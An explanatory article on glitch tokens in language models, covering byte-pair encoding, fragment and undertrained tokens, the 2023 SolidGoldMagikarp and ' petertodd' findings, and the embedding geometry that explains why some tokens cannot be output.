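# Glitch tokens, undertrained tokens and non-canonical tokenization in language models

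## How text is cut into tokens

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model behave abnormally. For example, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported that in early 2023 ChatGPT could not repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" and returned the word "distribute" instead.

A language model can only compute with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first converts text into numbers. It cuts the text into pieces called tokens, all from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that list. A token may be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. An English letter takes one byte of storage, and most other characters take several. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model whose tokenizer many later models reuse, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43,453. The leading space is part of the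 token, so "cat" and " cat" are separate entries.

The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next, and the tokenizer turns the chosen token numbers back into text. The model never receives letters, so it can learn about the spelling of " cat" only indirectly, from how that token is used in the training text.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a way to compress data, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text. Translation systems at the time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and used a dictionary for any others, which worked poorly for languages such as German that freely form long compounds. A fixed vocabulary of pieces smaller than words can represent words the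 system has never seen.

Training a BPE tokenizer starts from single characters or bytes. The program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that merge to an ordered list, and counts again. It does not join tokens across a word boundary, and it stops after a number of merges the developers set beforehand.

Suppose a corpus has three distinct words, with "low" appearing five times, "lower" twice and the meaningless string "qzk" six times. ("Low", "lower" and their counts come from the sample program of Sennrich and colleagues.) Four merges give the following.

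| Merge | Count of the pair | New token | The corpus afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| l + o | 7 | lo | lo·w (5), lo·w·e·r (2), q·z·k (6) |
| lo + w | 7 | low | low (5), low·e·r (2), q·z·k (6) |
| q + z | 6 | qz | low (5), low·e·r (2), qz·k (6) |
| qz + k | 6 | qzk | low (5), low·e·r (2), qzk (6) |

When two pairs tie, as l + o and o + w do at the start, the program picks the one it encountered first. The corpus has shrunk from 43 letters to 17 tokens, so the method works as compression.

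"Qzk" became a token solely because it was repeated, regardless of whether it means anything or whether its six occurrences came from six documents or from one line copied six times on the same page. "Lower" is an English word but did not become a token because it appeared only twice.

Applying the finished tokenizer to new text is called encoding, and it involves no counting. As *LLBPE* (2026) describes, the program splits the text into single bytes, finds neighbouring pairs that are in the merge list, applies the merge that is highest in the list, and repeats this until no listed pair remains. With the toy list, "lower" becomes low, e, r, even in a text that contains "lower" a thousand times, because e + r is not in the list. *LLBPE* also notes that a byte-level tokenizer can encode any input, because every single byte is a token. According to *Train It and Forget It* (2025), the merges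 are replayed in order so that the distribution of tokens in use roughly matches the distribution in training. The two match only as far as the new text resembles the training text.

### Fragment tokens

The toy vocabulary now has twelve entries, eight letters and four merge results. Two of the merge results, "lo" and "qz", no longer occur as separate tokens in the corpus, because every "lo" is now part of a "low" and every "qz" is part of a "qzk". They are fragment tokens, which are formed as steps towards a longer token, stay in the vocabulary and seldom occur on their own.

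BPE can leave a fragment in the vocabulary even after every occurrence of it in the training text has merged into a longer token. Sennrich and colleagues noted this in a footnote in 2015, after all occurrences of "safeguar" in their training text had merged into "safeguard". They had met no such token in testing and suggested undoing merges if one ever came up. *BPE Gets Picky* (Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "entucky", left over from "Kentucky", and explains that such tokens survive because BPE has to store the result of each merge. If it builds "low" by merging "lo" and "w", for example, it has to keep "lo". Fragments can also nest. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) lists "GoldMagikarp" inside " SolidGoldMagikarp", and a longer chain from "reportprint" through "embedreportprint" and "cloneembedreportprint" to "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint".

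The share of a real vocabulary that consists of fragments depends on how a fragment is defined. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio F1 / (F1 + F2), where F1 is the number of times a token occurs on its own in encoded text and F2 is the number of times it occurs inside longer tokens built from it. In the toy corpus, the ratio is 0 / (0 + 7) = 0 for "lo" and 7 / (7 + 0) = 1 for "low". Useful pieces such as the prefix "re" can also have a low ratio, because they mostly occur inside longer tokens, so *LiteToken* also requires a fragment to have few and predictable neighbours on at least one side. The token " includ" meets this condition because hardly anything follows it except "e", "es", "ed" or "ing".

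On a large sample of English web text, between 4 and 10 percent of the Latin-script tokens met both conditions in six widely used tokenizers, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen. The cut-offs differed between two groups of tokenizers, so the figures are more useful as rough estimates than for ranking the tokenizers.

Fragments sometimes appear when text is slightly unusual. The toy encoder splits "lore" into lo, r, e. Sun and colleagues give the example of the misspelling "asssembly", which a tokenizer may split into "ass" and "sembly". The token "sembly" rarely appears in a model's training data.

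### The tokenizer and the model learn from different text

Developers usually train the tokenizer and fix its vocabulary before they train the model. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes the tokenizer as a separate component that is typically trained on a smaller dataset. Ideally this dataset represents the model's training data, but often it does not. Suppose the developers of a toy model remove every page containing "qzk" before training the model. The token "qzk" stays in the vocabulary but never appears in the model's training data.

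The tokenizer's training data and the model's differ more when one project reuses another's tokenizer. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and Microsoft's Phi-2 both use the GPT-2 tokenizer but were trained on their own data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026) trained new models on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens with the tokenizer of SmolLM2, an existing small model, and added one marker of its own for some variants.

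Glitch tokens mostly come from this gap between the tokens in the tokenizer's list and those the model has learned from. The gap is avoidable in principle. GPT-NeoX's developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset, and Land and Bartolo found very few undertrained tokens in that model. The fragment "FFIRMED" showed up most consistently. This fits the toy example, where "lo" no longer occurs as a token even in the corpus that produced it.

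### Embeddings and logits

The model uses a token's number to look up a row in a table called the input embedding matrix. This row is the token's input embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2) that is the only information the model receives about that token. The model's layers combine these lists across the text and produce, at each position, a final internal vector, *h*, of the same length.

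A second table, the output embedding matrix, turns *h* into a prediction. It too holds one vector per token, *u*. The score of token *t*, its logit, is the product of the two vectors, meaning the sum of the products of their entries:

$$z_t = u_t \cdot h$$

The model then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Suppose vectors had only two entries and *h* were (2, 1). An output embedding of (1.5, 0.5) for "low" would give a logit of 3.5, one of (1, 0) for "e" would give 2, and one of (−1, −1) for "qzk" would give −3. If these were the only tokens, their probabilities would be about 82 percent, 18 percent and 0.1 percent. If a token's output embedding points away from *h* whatever the text, the model will therefore almost never write that token. Some models, such as GPT-J, also add a constant to each token's logit.

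Some models use the same matrix for input and output, in which case their embeddings are called "tied". GPT-2 has tied embeddings, while GPT-J, which uses the same tokenizer, has untied ones. One reason to tie them is to save parameters. Sun and colleagues estimate that a tenth of the vocabulary accounts for 2.6 percent of all parameters in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.5 percent in the 32-billion-parameter one, so the whole vocabulary takes up roughly a quarter of the smaller model. Qwen ties the embeddings in models with up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion upwards.

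If a token never appears in the training text, its input embedding is never used in training, so prediction errors don't correct it. Weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at each step, may still change it. The token's output embedding is used in every prediction because each probability depends on the logits of the entire vocabulary, and training steadily lowers the logit of a token that is never the right answer. With tied embeddings, the same list of numbers serves as both input and output embedding, so prediction errors still change it through its output role.

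### Canonical and non-canonical tokenization

A BPE tokenizer always produces the same sequence of tokens for a given text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this sequence the canonical tokenization. Other sequences from the same vocabulary that decode to the same text are non-canonical. For example, the canonical tokenization of " cat" may be the single token " cat", but a space followed by "cat", or by "c" and "at", decodes to the same characters.

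In the toy vocabulary, "low" has one canonical form and two others, lo·w and l·o·w. There is no l·ow because "ow" is not a token. Leaving spaces aside, ten copies of "low" can be cut in 3^10, or 59,049, ways, and only one is canonical. The number of ways grows exponentially with the length of the text.

A misspelling such as "lowwer" is a different text with its own canonical tokenization (low, w, e, r). When someone types into a chat window, the model receives the canonical sequence for whatever they typed, including any typos. Giving a model a non-canonical sequence requires control of the tokenization step. With an open model, a researcher can pass in the token numbers for l, o and w directly, or make the encoder skip merges at random, which is called BPE-dropout.

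Some tokens never occur in any canonical sequence. To find them, Land and Bartolo decoded each token to text and encoded that text again. If they did not get the same token back, they classed it as unreachable. Fragments normally pass this check, since "lo" on its own encodes to "lo". Tokens are usually unreachable because of configuration errors or clashes between learned tokens and tokens that developers added by hand. In Cohere's Command R models, over 1,400 emoji tokens were unreachable, and all of them appeared untrained.

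### Undertrained, glitch and special tokens

An undertrained token is one that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo reserve "untrained" for cases with clear evidence that the token never appeared. Both terms describe a token's training history, while "glitch token" describes how a model handles it, although usage varies. Land and Bartolo apply "glitch token" to tokens that are nearly or entirely absent from training, whereas *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any token that a model fails to repeat, spell, or count the characters of.

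The share of tokens counted as glitch tokens depends heavily on the test. Tang and colleagues used three tests and classified 17 percent of the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo looked for severely undertrained tokens, checked the candidates by asking models to repeat them, and typically confirmed between 0.1 and 1 percent of a vocabulary. Part of the difference probably comes from the character-counting test, which is hard for any system that receives no letters and is a poor measure of how often a token occurred in training.

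A token can also fail the repetition test after plenty of training. In AI21's Jamba model, Land and Bartolo found a start-of-text marker that had clearly occurred in the training data, yet the model's highest probability of writing it was about one in a hundred million. The marker appears only at the beginning of an input, so the model has no chance to learn to produce it.

That marker is a special token. Developers define special tokens by hand, instead of getting them from the merging procedure, for purposes such as marking the end of a text, and these tokens usually bypass the normal cutting of text. Some are only placeholders. GPT-J has 143 dummy tokens, added only to bring the vocabulary from 50,257 up to 50,400, a number that divides more conveniently. Developers expect such placeholders to be untrained, so finding them is of little interest, but they are useful as a known sample of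 what untrained tokens look like. The status of a special token is not always what its developers intended, because markers also appear as plain text in code repositories and guides to language models, and some tokenizers convert that text into the actual special token.

### Base models and post-trained models

Whether a model has been post-trained also affects nearly every experiment on these tokens. A base model has learned only to continue text. Post-training is a later, smaller stage in which developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This stage commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and answers. Normally, only the answer tokens count towards the training error, as Zheng and colleagues explain.

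Base models and instruction-tuned models need different tests because base models are not trained to follow instructions, such as a request to repeat a string. Rumbelow and Watkins found that GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are base models, almost never repeated an anomalous token when asked to. They switched to a prompt that showed three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a fourth string for the model to copy.

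## SolidGoldMagikarp and the first glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) published the first long list of glitch tokens in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* on 5 February 2023. They found the tokens by accident during two months at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, while working on a method for finding prompts that make a language model produce a chosen output. They mostly called them "weird tokens", and the name "glitch tokens" caught on in online discussion soon after.

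### How the tokens turned up

The method starts with a random prompt and changes it step by step to make a chosen output more probable. Researchers do something similar with image classifiers when they adjust a picture's pixels to maximize the probability that the classifier assigns to "goldfish". Tokens, unlike pixels, can't change by tiny amounts, so Rumbelow and Watkins adjusted embeddings instead and kept pulling them back towards the embeddings of real tokens.

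This only works if tokens with related meanings have nearby embeddings. They had found this to be largely true by running k-means clustering on the embeddings of the GPT vocabulary. K-means sorts vectors into a fixed number of groups by putting each vector in the group whose average, or centroid, is nearest, recalculating the centroids, and repeating until the groups stop changing. To see what a group was about, they looked up the token closest to its centroid, expecting a typical member. Repeated runs gave the same few control characters and strings such as " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", most of which belonged to a different group.

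They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest vectors. Their second guess, that many of them lay unusually close to the centroid of the whole vocabulary, held up better. In GPT-J, the average token is 1.00 away from the centroid, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 away.

A token in that position is close to the centre of many groups at once. Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and the members of a group differ a little in most of them, so each member is far from the group's average. If the members all lie at distance 1 from the overall centroid and their average lies at 0.5 from it, the mean squared distance from the members to their average is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.87. A token exactly at the overall centroid is only 0.5 from the group's average, closer than the typical member.

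The pattern does not hold in every model. In a follow-up a day later, Rumbelow and Watkins compared GPT-J with GPT2-small and GPT2-xl, the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2. In GPT2-small, the weird tokens " externalToEVA" and " TheNitrome" were among the tokens closest to the centroid, but "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity", also weird tokens, were among the farthest. In GPT2-xl, ordinary words such as " It" and " There" were closest to the centroid, and the weird tokens tended to be as far from it as possible. Distance from the centroid therefore helped to find these tokens but cannot be used to define them.

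### The repetition test

Web searches for the strings turned up little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about them and got bewildering answers. They then wrote twelve slightly different versions of the request "Please can you repeat back the string '...' to me?"

ChatGPT was poorly suited to this because it changed from day to day and users couldn't control its temperature, the setting that determines how much chance affects the choice of the next token. They switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and ran it at temperature 0. At that setting a model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same output.

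Rumbelow and Watkins searched the whole vocabulary by putting each of the 50,257 tokens into a request of this kind. A program compared the outputs with the original strings, ignoring quotation marks and capitalization, and ruled out all but a few thousand tokens. They then asked ChatGPT to repeat the remaining tokens in lists of 50, which left 374, or 0.7 percent of the vocabulary.

They judged 133 of the 374 to be "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The confused tokens are mostly pieces of familiar words. ChatGPT completed "bsite" to "website", "ignty" to "sovereignty" and "ysics" to "physics". It could write these pieces when a prompt led up to them but had great difficulty writing them alone.

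The boundary between the two groups is loose, as Rumbelow and Watkins acknowledged. " Leilan" and "aterasu" are on both the list of 241 and the weird list, which later grew to 141. The first filter also used only one model, davinci-instruct-beta, so it dropped any token that model repeated correctly, even if ChatGPT might have failed to repeat it.

Rumbelow and Watkins tested GPT-2 and GPT-J using the prompt with three worked examples mentioned above. They counted how many strings each model copied correctly and ran the same test on random English words and on nonsense strings of letters and digits.

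| Model | 85 anomalous tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 (21%) | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 (51%) | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 (20%) | 100 | 100 |

GPT-J copied all of the nonsense strings, so strange-looking text is not in itself hard to copy. A tokenizer splits a nonsense string into short, common tokens that the model only has to copy in order, but the model receives an anomalous token as one unfamiliar unit.

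### What the models did

The table gives examples of the main kinds of failure, all from requests to repeat a string.

| Behaviour | String in the request | Output | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling | most of the weird tokens | nothing after the opening quotation mark | ChatGPT |
| Evasion | many tokens | "I can't hear you." | davinci-instruct-beta |
| Evasion | many tokens | "You are not authorized to access this information." | davinci-instruct-beta |
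| Another word | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | "distribute" | ChatGPT |
| Another word | " TheNitromeFan" | "182" | ChatGPT |
| Another word | " DevOnline" | "dog" | davinci-instruct-beta |
| Another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers" | davinci-instruct-beta |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." | davinci-instruct-beta |
| Failed spelling | "SpaceEngineers" | "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" | davinci-instruct-beta |

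The substituted word varied by model. In a Twitter thread of 2 February 2023, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, one contributor reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, very reliably returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", while text-davinci-002 returned "disperse". Related models made similar enough substitutions that EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* used them to identify models.

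A few substitutions kept part of the original. Davinci-instruct-beta turned "TPPStreamerBot" into "TPP practition" and "InstoreAndOnline" into "Institute" or "Instruction", so its embeddings for those tokens evidently held some information about how they begin. Other outputs had no visible connection with the request. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15 percent of the many thousands of outputs they collected from this model contained " newcom", a piece of "newcomer" that GPT models can repeat without trouble. They never found out why it appeared so often. GPT-2 and GPT-J did not produce it in this way. Their evasive outputs were blander and often repeated apologies, although GPT2-xl occasionally looped on claims about being the most powerful being in the world.

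The outputs also varied at temperature 0. Asked to repeat "StreamerBot", davinci-instruct-beta sometimes produced the insult and sometimes a remark about not understanding. For " guiActiveUn" it produced "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." about equally often.

Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors made the outputs differ between runs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the last digits can vary because the hardware does not always add numbers in the same order. This normally has no effect because one token has a clearly higher logit than the others. But if the top two logits are 7.400001 and 7.400002, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the two outputs diverge from that point on. This explanation works only if a token the model has barely trained on leaves several continuations with nearly equal logits, which is plausible, but they offered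 no measurements to support it.

Small changes to a prompt, such as swapping "Please can you" for "Can you please" or single for double quotation marks, could also give an entirely different output, so any one quoted output is weak evidence about a token. The firmest findings, such as ChatGPT's "distribute" response, held up across many rewordings and repeats.

### The apparent patch, and " davidjl" in GPT-4

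When asked to repeat " Smartstocks", ChatGPT at first answered "Followers" and a couple of weeks later "406". By early February it stalled. On 14 February 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched, while GPT-3 models on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for testing its models, still misbehaved. They inferred the patch from ChatGPT's outward behaviour.

Before that date, " petertodd" was a single token, and ChatGPT wrote strange, almost mystical verse about it. Afterwards it wrote doggerel praising the Bitcoin developer Peter K. Todd. In *The ' petertodd' phenomenon*, Watkins (2023) suggested that the string now probably reached the model as three tokens, " pet", "erto" and "dd", which it could connect with the names Peter and Todd. If he was right, the change was in how ChatGPT split text into tokens, and nobody had needed to repair the old token's embedding.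 Fell, a forum member who had examined glitch tokens in GPT-2, noted that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens instead of the old 50,257. If ChatGPT switched to the new vocabulary, that would explain the patch.

The old string " davidjl" still caused trouble in GPT-4. When told to repeat or process it, the model treated it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL", as the software developer Simon Willison recorded in June 2023 in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. These outputs are closer to the original than "distribute" is to " SolidGoldMagikarp". For example, "JDL" uses only letters from " davidjl".

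Willison gave the token's number as 23,282, which is its number in the GPT-2 vocabulary. GPT-4 has a different vocabulary, so this does not show that GPT-4 reads the string as one token. But GPT-4's behaviour suggests that it does, and Fell recalled "davidjl" as the only old glitch token to have carried over.

### Where the strings came from

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected from the look of the strings that they came from the back-ends of online shops, Reddit threads and game log files, and that OpenAI had left much of this material out of the text used to train the models themselves. They and their readers searched for the strings and found the source of most of them.

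Six of the glitch tokens come from usernames on r/counting, a subreddit whose members take turns posting the next whole number. " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " RandomRedditorWithNo", " Smartstocks" and " Adinida" are the names of prolific members listed in its table of top counters, and " davidjl" is a shortened form of "davidjl123". Willison gives davidjl123's total as 163,477 posts. Because a username appears beside each of its owner's posts, these names are very frequent in any text collection that contains the threads, so byte-pair encoding would readily merge each one into a single token.

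Another group of tokens comes from an online shop. The code behind a page selling a dress contained "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "inventoryQuantity", "isSpecialOrderable", "quickShip" and several more, all labels that the shop's software attaches to its products. These labels would recur across the shop's pages.

The largest share of these tokens came from games. "ForgeModLoader" and "MpServer" come from Minecraft logs, "PsyNetMessage" from Rocket League, and ten tokens, including " attRot" and " srfN", from Kerbal Space Program. " Leilan", " Skydragon", " Mechdragon" and "TAMADRA" are characters in the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. There is direct evidence for the origin of this group. Watkins reports that a reader found mangled text dumps associated with the game in the publicly accessible fifth of the text that OpenAI used to build the vocabulary. The Japanese token " サーティワン" ("thirty-one")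 seems to come from a promotion in which Baskin-Robbins, an ice cream chain known for its 31 flavours, sponsored a dungeon in the game.

Some tokens consist of garbled text. The characters "ÃÂ", which typically appear when software decodes text with the wrong character table, form tokens of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 characters. The lengths double because, when a text contains very long runs of the same pair, each step of the merging procedure joins two copies of the previous token.

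Nobody explained "?????-?????-", the string that drew the crudest insult from davinci-instruct-beta. " petertodd" and " gmaxwell" match the usernames of Bitcoin developers Peter Todd and Greg Maxwell, but readers disagreed about how those names became frequent enough to enter the vocabulary.

A string's origin explains why it is in the vocabulary, but explaining its odd effect on a model also requires assuming that the string rarely appeared in the model's training data. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* gives some support for this assumption. It counts how many of 20,610 files from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training text, contain each GPT-2 token. The rarest tokens overlap heavily with the 2023 list of glitch tokens.

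### The " petertodd" posts

The token " petertodd" drew more attention than any other, mostly because the outputs were so dark. Watkins's reports on it combine a record of outputs, with counts, and his interpretation of them. He stressed that the token's name has nothing to do with the character of the man who uses it.

He got the first striking output when he made a prompt less polite. He told davinci-instruct-beta, at temperature 0, to repeat the string back "immediately!", and it spelled out "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" with hyphens between the letters. The same wording produced nothing noteworthy with other glitch tokens.

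He then ran prompts at temperature 0.7, usually 250 times each. When he asked davinci-instruct-beta which character from the Bible was most closely related to " petertodd", 112 of 250 outputs were Satan, the Devil, Lucifer or the Antichrist. The equivalent question about *Doctor Who* produced the villain, the Master, 151 times. These results need to be compared with those for an ordinary name, because a model may favour famous characters, including villains, whatever string it is given.

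Watkins did make comparisons for three other prompts, which he gave to text-davinci-003. He replaced " petertodd" with the invented name "petertogg" and with " gmaxwell", another glitch token of similar origin, and counted the outputs that referred to artificial intelligence.

| Prompt | " petertodd" | "petertogg" | " gmaxwell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do you get when you cross ... with language? | about 35% | about 4% | 6% |
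| What do you get if you allowed ... to steer human civilisation? | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |
| Tell me something reassuring about ... | about 15% | none | none |

None of these prompts mentions computers, so the token itself must have pushed the outputs toward that topic. In response to 2,000 requests for a poem about " petertodd", text-davinci-003 wrote 1,042 poems that mentioned " Leilan" instead and only 12 that mentioned " petertodd".

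Watkins's interpretation goes much further. He described " petertodd" as a kind of universal antagonist in two of the GPT-3 models, linked it to entropy, and treated " Leilan" as its opposite, a great mother goddess. Given two versions of a request to repeat " petertodd", text-davinci-003 answered "Kerrigan", the name of a character in the game *StarCraft*, and "Kurzweil", the name of a futurist. Watkins took these two names as a sign that the model associated the token with ascent to godhead.

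His method also tended to amplify dramatic output. In one case he liked the first lines of an output that compared " petertodd" to a planet and called it a self-modifying loop, so he pasted them into the next prompt and generated again. The results included some of the most menacing text in the post, but the new prompt already contained the theme. He conceded that an interview prompt presenting " petertodd" as an arrogant entity inside a language model had a similar problem.

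In an experiment described in a comment on Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up post, a reader found that a prompt about glitch tokens produced similar output with the tokens removed. He had given text-davinci-003 a list of glitch tokens, described it as a coded language in which an entity expressed its inner state, and asked for a sentence in which the entity described itself. The output was a boast about being a powerful being. When he ran the prompt without the list, the output was another grand declaration, this time from a sentient being striving to fulfil its purpose. He considered this a significant reason to think he had been seeing patterns in noise.

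The themes also changed with the model. When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 to match " petertodd" with characters, it matched the token more readily with the biblical priest Melchizedek and the robot C-3PO than with villains. Fell found that GPT-2 associated " petertodd" fairly well with cryptocurrency, the token's actual source.

Watkins argued that mathematics might explain why the token caused erratic behaviour but not why it caused this particular kind. Part of the explanation is that even a barely trained token has a fixed embedding, which resembles the embeddings of some words more than others. The model then treats the token somewhat like those words in every prompt, so we should expect a recurring theme. If the nearest words in davinci-instruct-beta were ones like "antagonist" and "tyrant", which often appeared in its outputs, that would help explain the dark poems.

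Checking this would require GPT-3's embeddings, which OpenAI has not published. Watkins records in *' petertodd''s last stand* (2024) that OpenAI also announced it would withdraw all GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, which prevented further experiments on them.

### Why a model may be unable to write a token

GPT-2 and GPT-J have open weights, so researchers can examine their embedding vectors directly. The position of a token's output embedding among the others gives the clearest explanation of why a model cannot write that token.

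As described earlier, the logit of token *t* is the product of its output embedding *u* and the final internal vector *h*. Suppose the output embedding of *t* is a weighted average of the output embeddings of other tokens, with weights *w* that are never negative and add up to one:

$$u_t = \sum_i w_i u_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Multiplying both sides by *h* gives the logits:

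$$z_t = u_t \cdot h = \sum_i w_i \,(u_i \cdot h) = \sum_i w_i z_i \le \max_i z_i$$

An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, so for any *h*, some other token has a logit at least as high as that of *t*, and *t* is never strictly the top choice. *t* can tie for first place only if every token with a positive weight ties with it.

In a toy example, the tokens "sun", "sea" and "ice" have the output embeddings (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). A fourth token, "xq", has the embedding (0.5, 0), which is half the embedding of "sun" plus a quarter of each of the other two.

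| *h* | "sun" | "sea" | "ice" | "xq" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | 3 | −1 | −0.5 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

If you draw the first three tokens as the corners of a triangle, "xq" lies inside it. In more dimensions, too, only tokens at the outer corners of the cloud can have the single highest logit. At temperature 0 the model will therefore never write "xq". At higher temperatures it might by chance, but with a probability of at most 50 percent, because another token is always at least as likely. If a model adds a constant to each logit, the constant acts like one more entry in the embedding, so the argument still works if the constants average in the same way as the embeddings.

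*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* (2023) tests whether real glitch tokens lie in the interior by generating random vectors to stand in for *h* and recording which token each one predicts. The vectors never predicted 510 of the tokens, including 85 of the 133 weird tokens, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp". A random sample of 510 tokens from the vocabulary would contain one or two weird tokens.

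To check whether some tokens would never be predicted by chance, the experimenter ran the same procedure on 50,257 random embeddings. It predicted every one at least 16 times. In a random cloud of points with so many dimensions, practically every point is an outer corner, so a token that is never predicted is in an unusual place.

This is good evidence for an unusual position and slightly weaker evidence for an interior one. A token just outside the interior could score highest for a very narrow range of directions that the random vectors missed. The experimenter had not confirmed the result by an exact method, such as checking whether suitable weights exist for each token.

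The results also leave 48 of the 133 weird tokens unexplained, because random vectors did predict those, and 425 tokens that random vectors never predicted were not on the weird list. The post left open why training put these embeddings in the interior. The repetition scores partly fit the idea. GPT2-xl, in which the weird tokens lie far from the centre, copied 51 percent of them, while GPT2-small copied only 21 percent. GPT-J fits less well because it has separate input and output matrices, so a token can be central in one but not the other.

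The same geometry suggests why a model would write one particular word in place of another. Suppose a model is about to write "xq" and its final vector points in the direction of that token's own embedding, with *h* = (0.5, 0). The logit of "xq" is then 0.25, but the logit of "sun" is 1, so the model writes "sun". Some GPT-2 tokens do have a larger dot product with another token's output embedding than with their own. The same may have happened when ChatGPT wrote "distribute", but we can't tell without GPT-3's output matrix.

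One exchange also suggests that the trouble began when the model read the token. A commenter on the follow-up post asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with " SolidGoldMagikarp" and got "Disperse", "Allocate", "Circulate" and similar words. The request did not require the model to write the token, so the model seems to have read it as a word meaning "distribute". For " gmaxwell", however, it correctly listed "Cryptocurrency" and "Bitcoin".

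A model that cannot output the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" could still write the same string in smaller tokens, starting with " Solid" and "Gold", if it had learned how the token is spelled.

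## Why some tokens are hardly trained

The gap between the tokens in a tokenizer's vocabulary and those a model has learned has several causes.

### Text that reached the tokenizer but not the model

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that OpenAI had removed the sources of the odd strings from the models' training text. Outsiders can't check this directly because OpenAI has released only part of that text. They can, however, compare models that have the same tokenizer but different training text. Since these models share a vocabulary, any difference in the number of undertrained tokens must come from the training.

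Land and Bartolo ran their repetition test on many open models and counted the tokens that each model would hardly ever write.

| Tokenizer | Model | Training text | Embeddings | Confirmed undertrained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | OpenAI's WebText | tied | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | Microsoft's own selection | untied | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | the Pile | untied | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX | the Pile | untied | 10 |
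| GPT-NeoX | Pythia | the Pile | untied | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | Dolma | untied | 178 |

Both vocabularies have about 50,000 entries, so even 200 tokens is only 0.4 percent.

The three models that use GPT-2's tokenizer are hard to compare because they differ in many other ways. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, puts GPT-2's training text at about 10 billion tokens and notes that developers at the time tended to go through their data several times. GPT-J processed 402 billion tokens, according to EleutherAI's model page, *GPT-J 6B*. More text gives a rare string more chances to appear, so if only quantity mattered, GPT-J should have fewer undertrained tokens than GPT-2 XL, but it has three times as many.

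One possible reason is that the Pile, a dataset EleutherAI assembled from many sources, contains less of the text that GPT-2's odd tokens came from. Another is that GPT-2 XL ties its embeddings, meaning it uses the same vector for a token as input and as output. Training therefore corrects a rare token's vector both when the model reads the token and when it should have predicted it. GPT-J has separate input and output vectors, so each gets only some of these corrections. The counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

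The other group allows a better comparison. GPT-NeoX and Pythia share a tokenizer and a training dataset, the Pile, and have nearly the same number of undertrained tokens despite differing in size. OLMo v1.7, from the Allen Institute for AI, has almost the same tokenizer but was trained on a different dataset, Dolma, and has more than twelve times as many undertrained tokens as Pythia. Its training recipe also differs, but the change of dataset is by far the most likely cause of so large a gap. The GPT-NeoX developers built the vocabulary from the Pile, so it suits that dataset.

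Filtering is only one cause of such a mismatch. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined three models that specialize in writing code. In two of them, Google's CodeGemma and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder, most undertrained tokens are non-Latin words or characters. Both models have large vocabularies that include tokens from many human languages, but text in those languages is probably scarce in the code they were trained on.

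### Strings repeated in a single source

Real tokenizers also contain strings that, like "qzk" in the toy vocabulary, were included only because they were repeated often. Land and Bartolo traced some undertrained tokens of StarCoder2, an open model for code, to single documents, including a file of Lorem ipsum, the dummy Latin that designers use to fill a page, and a file connected with the word game Wordle.

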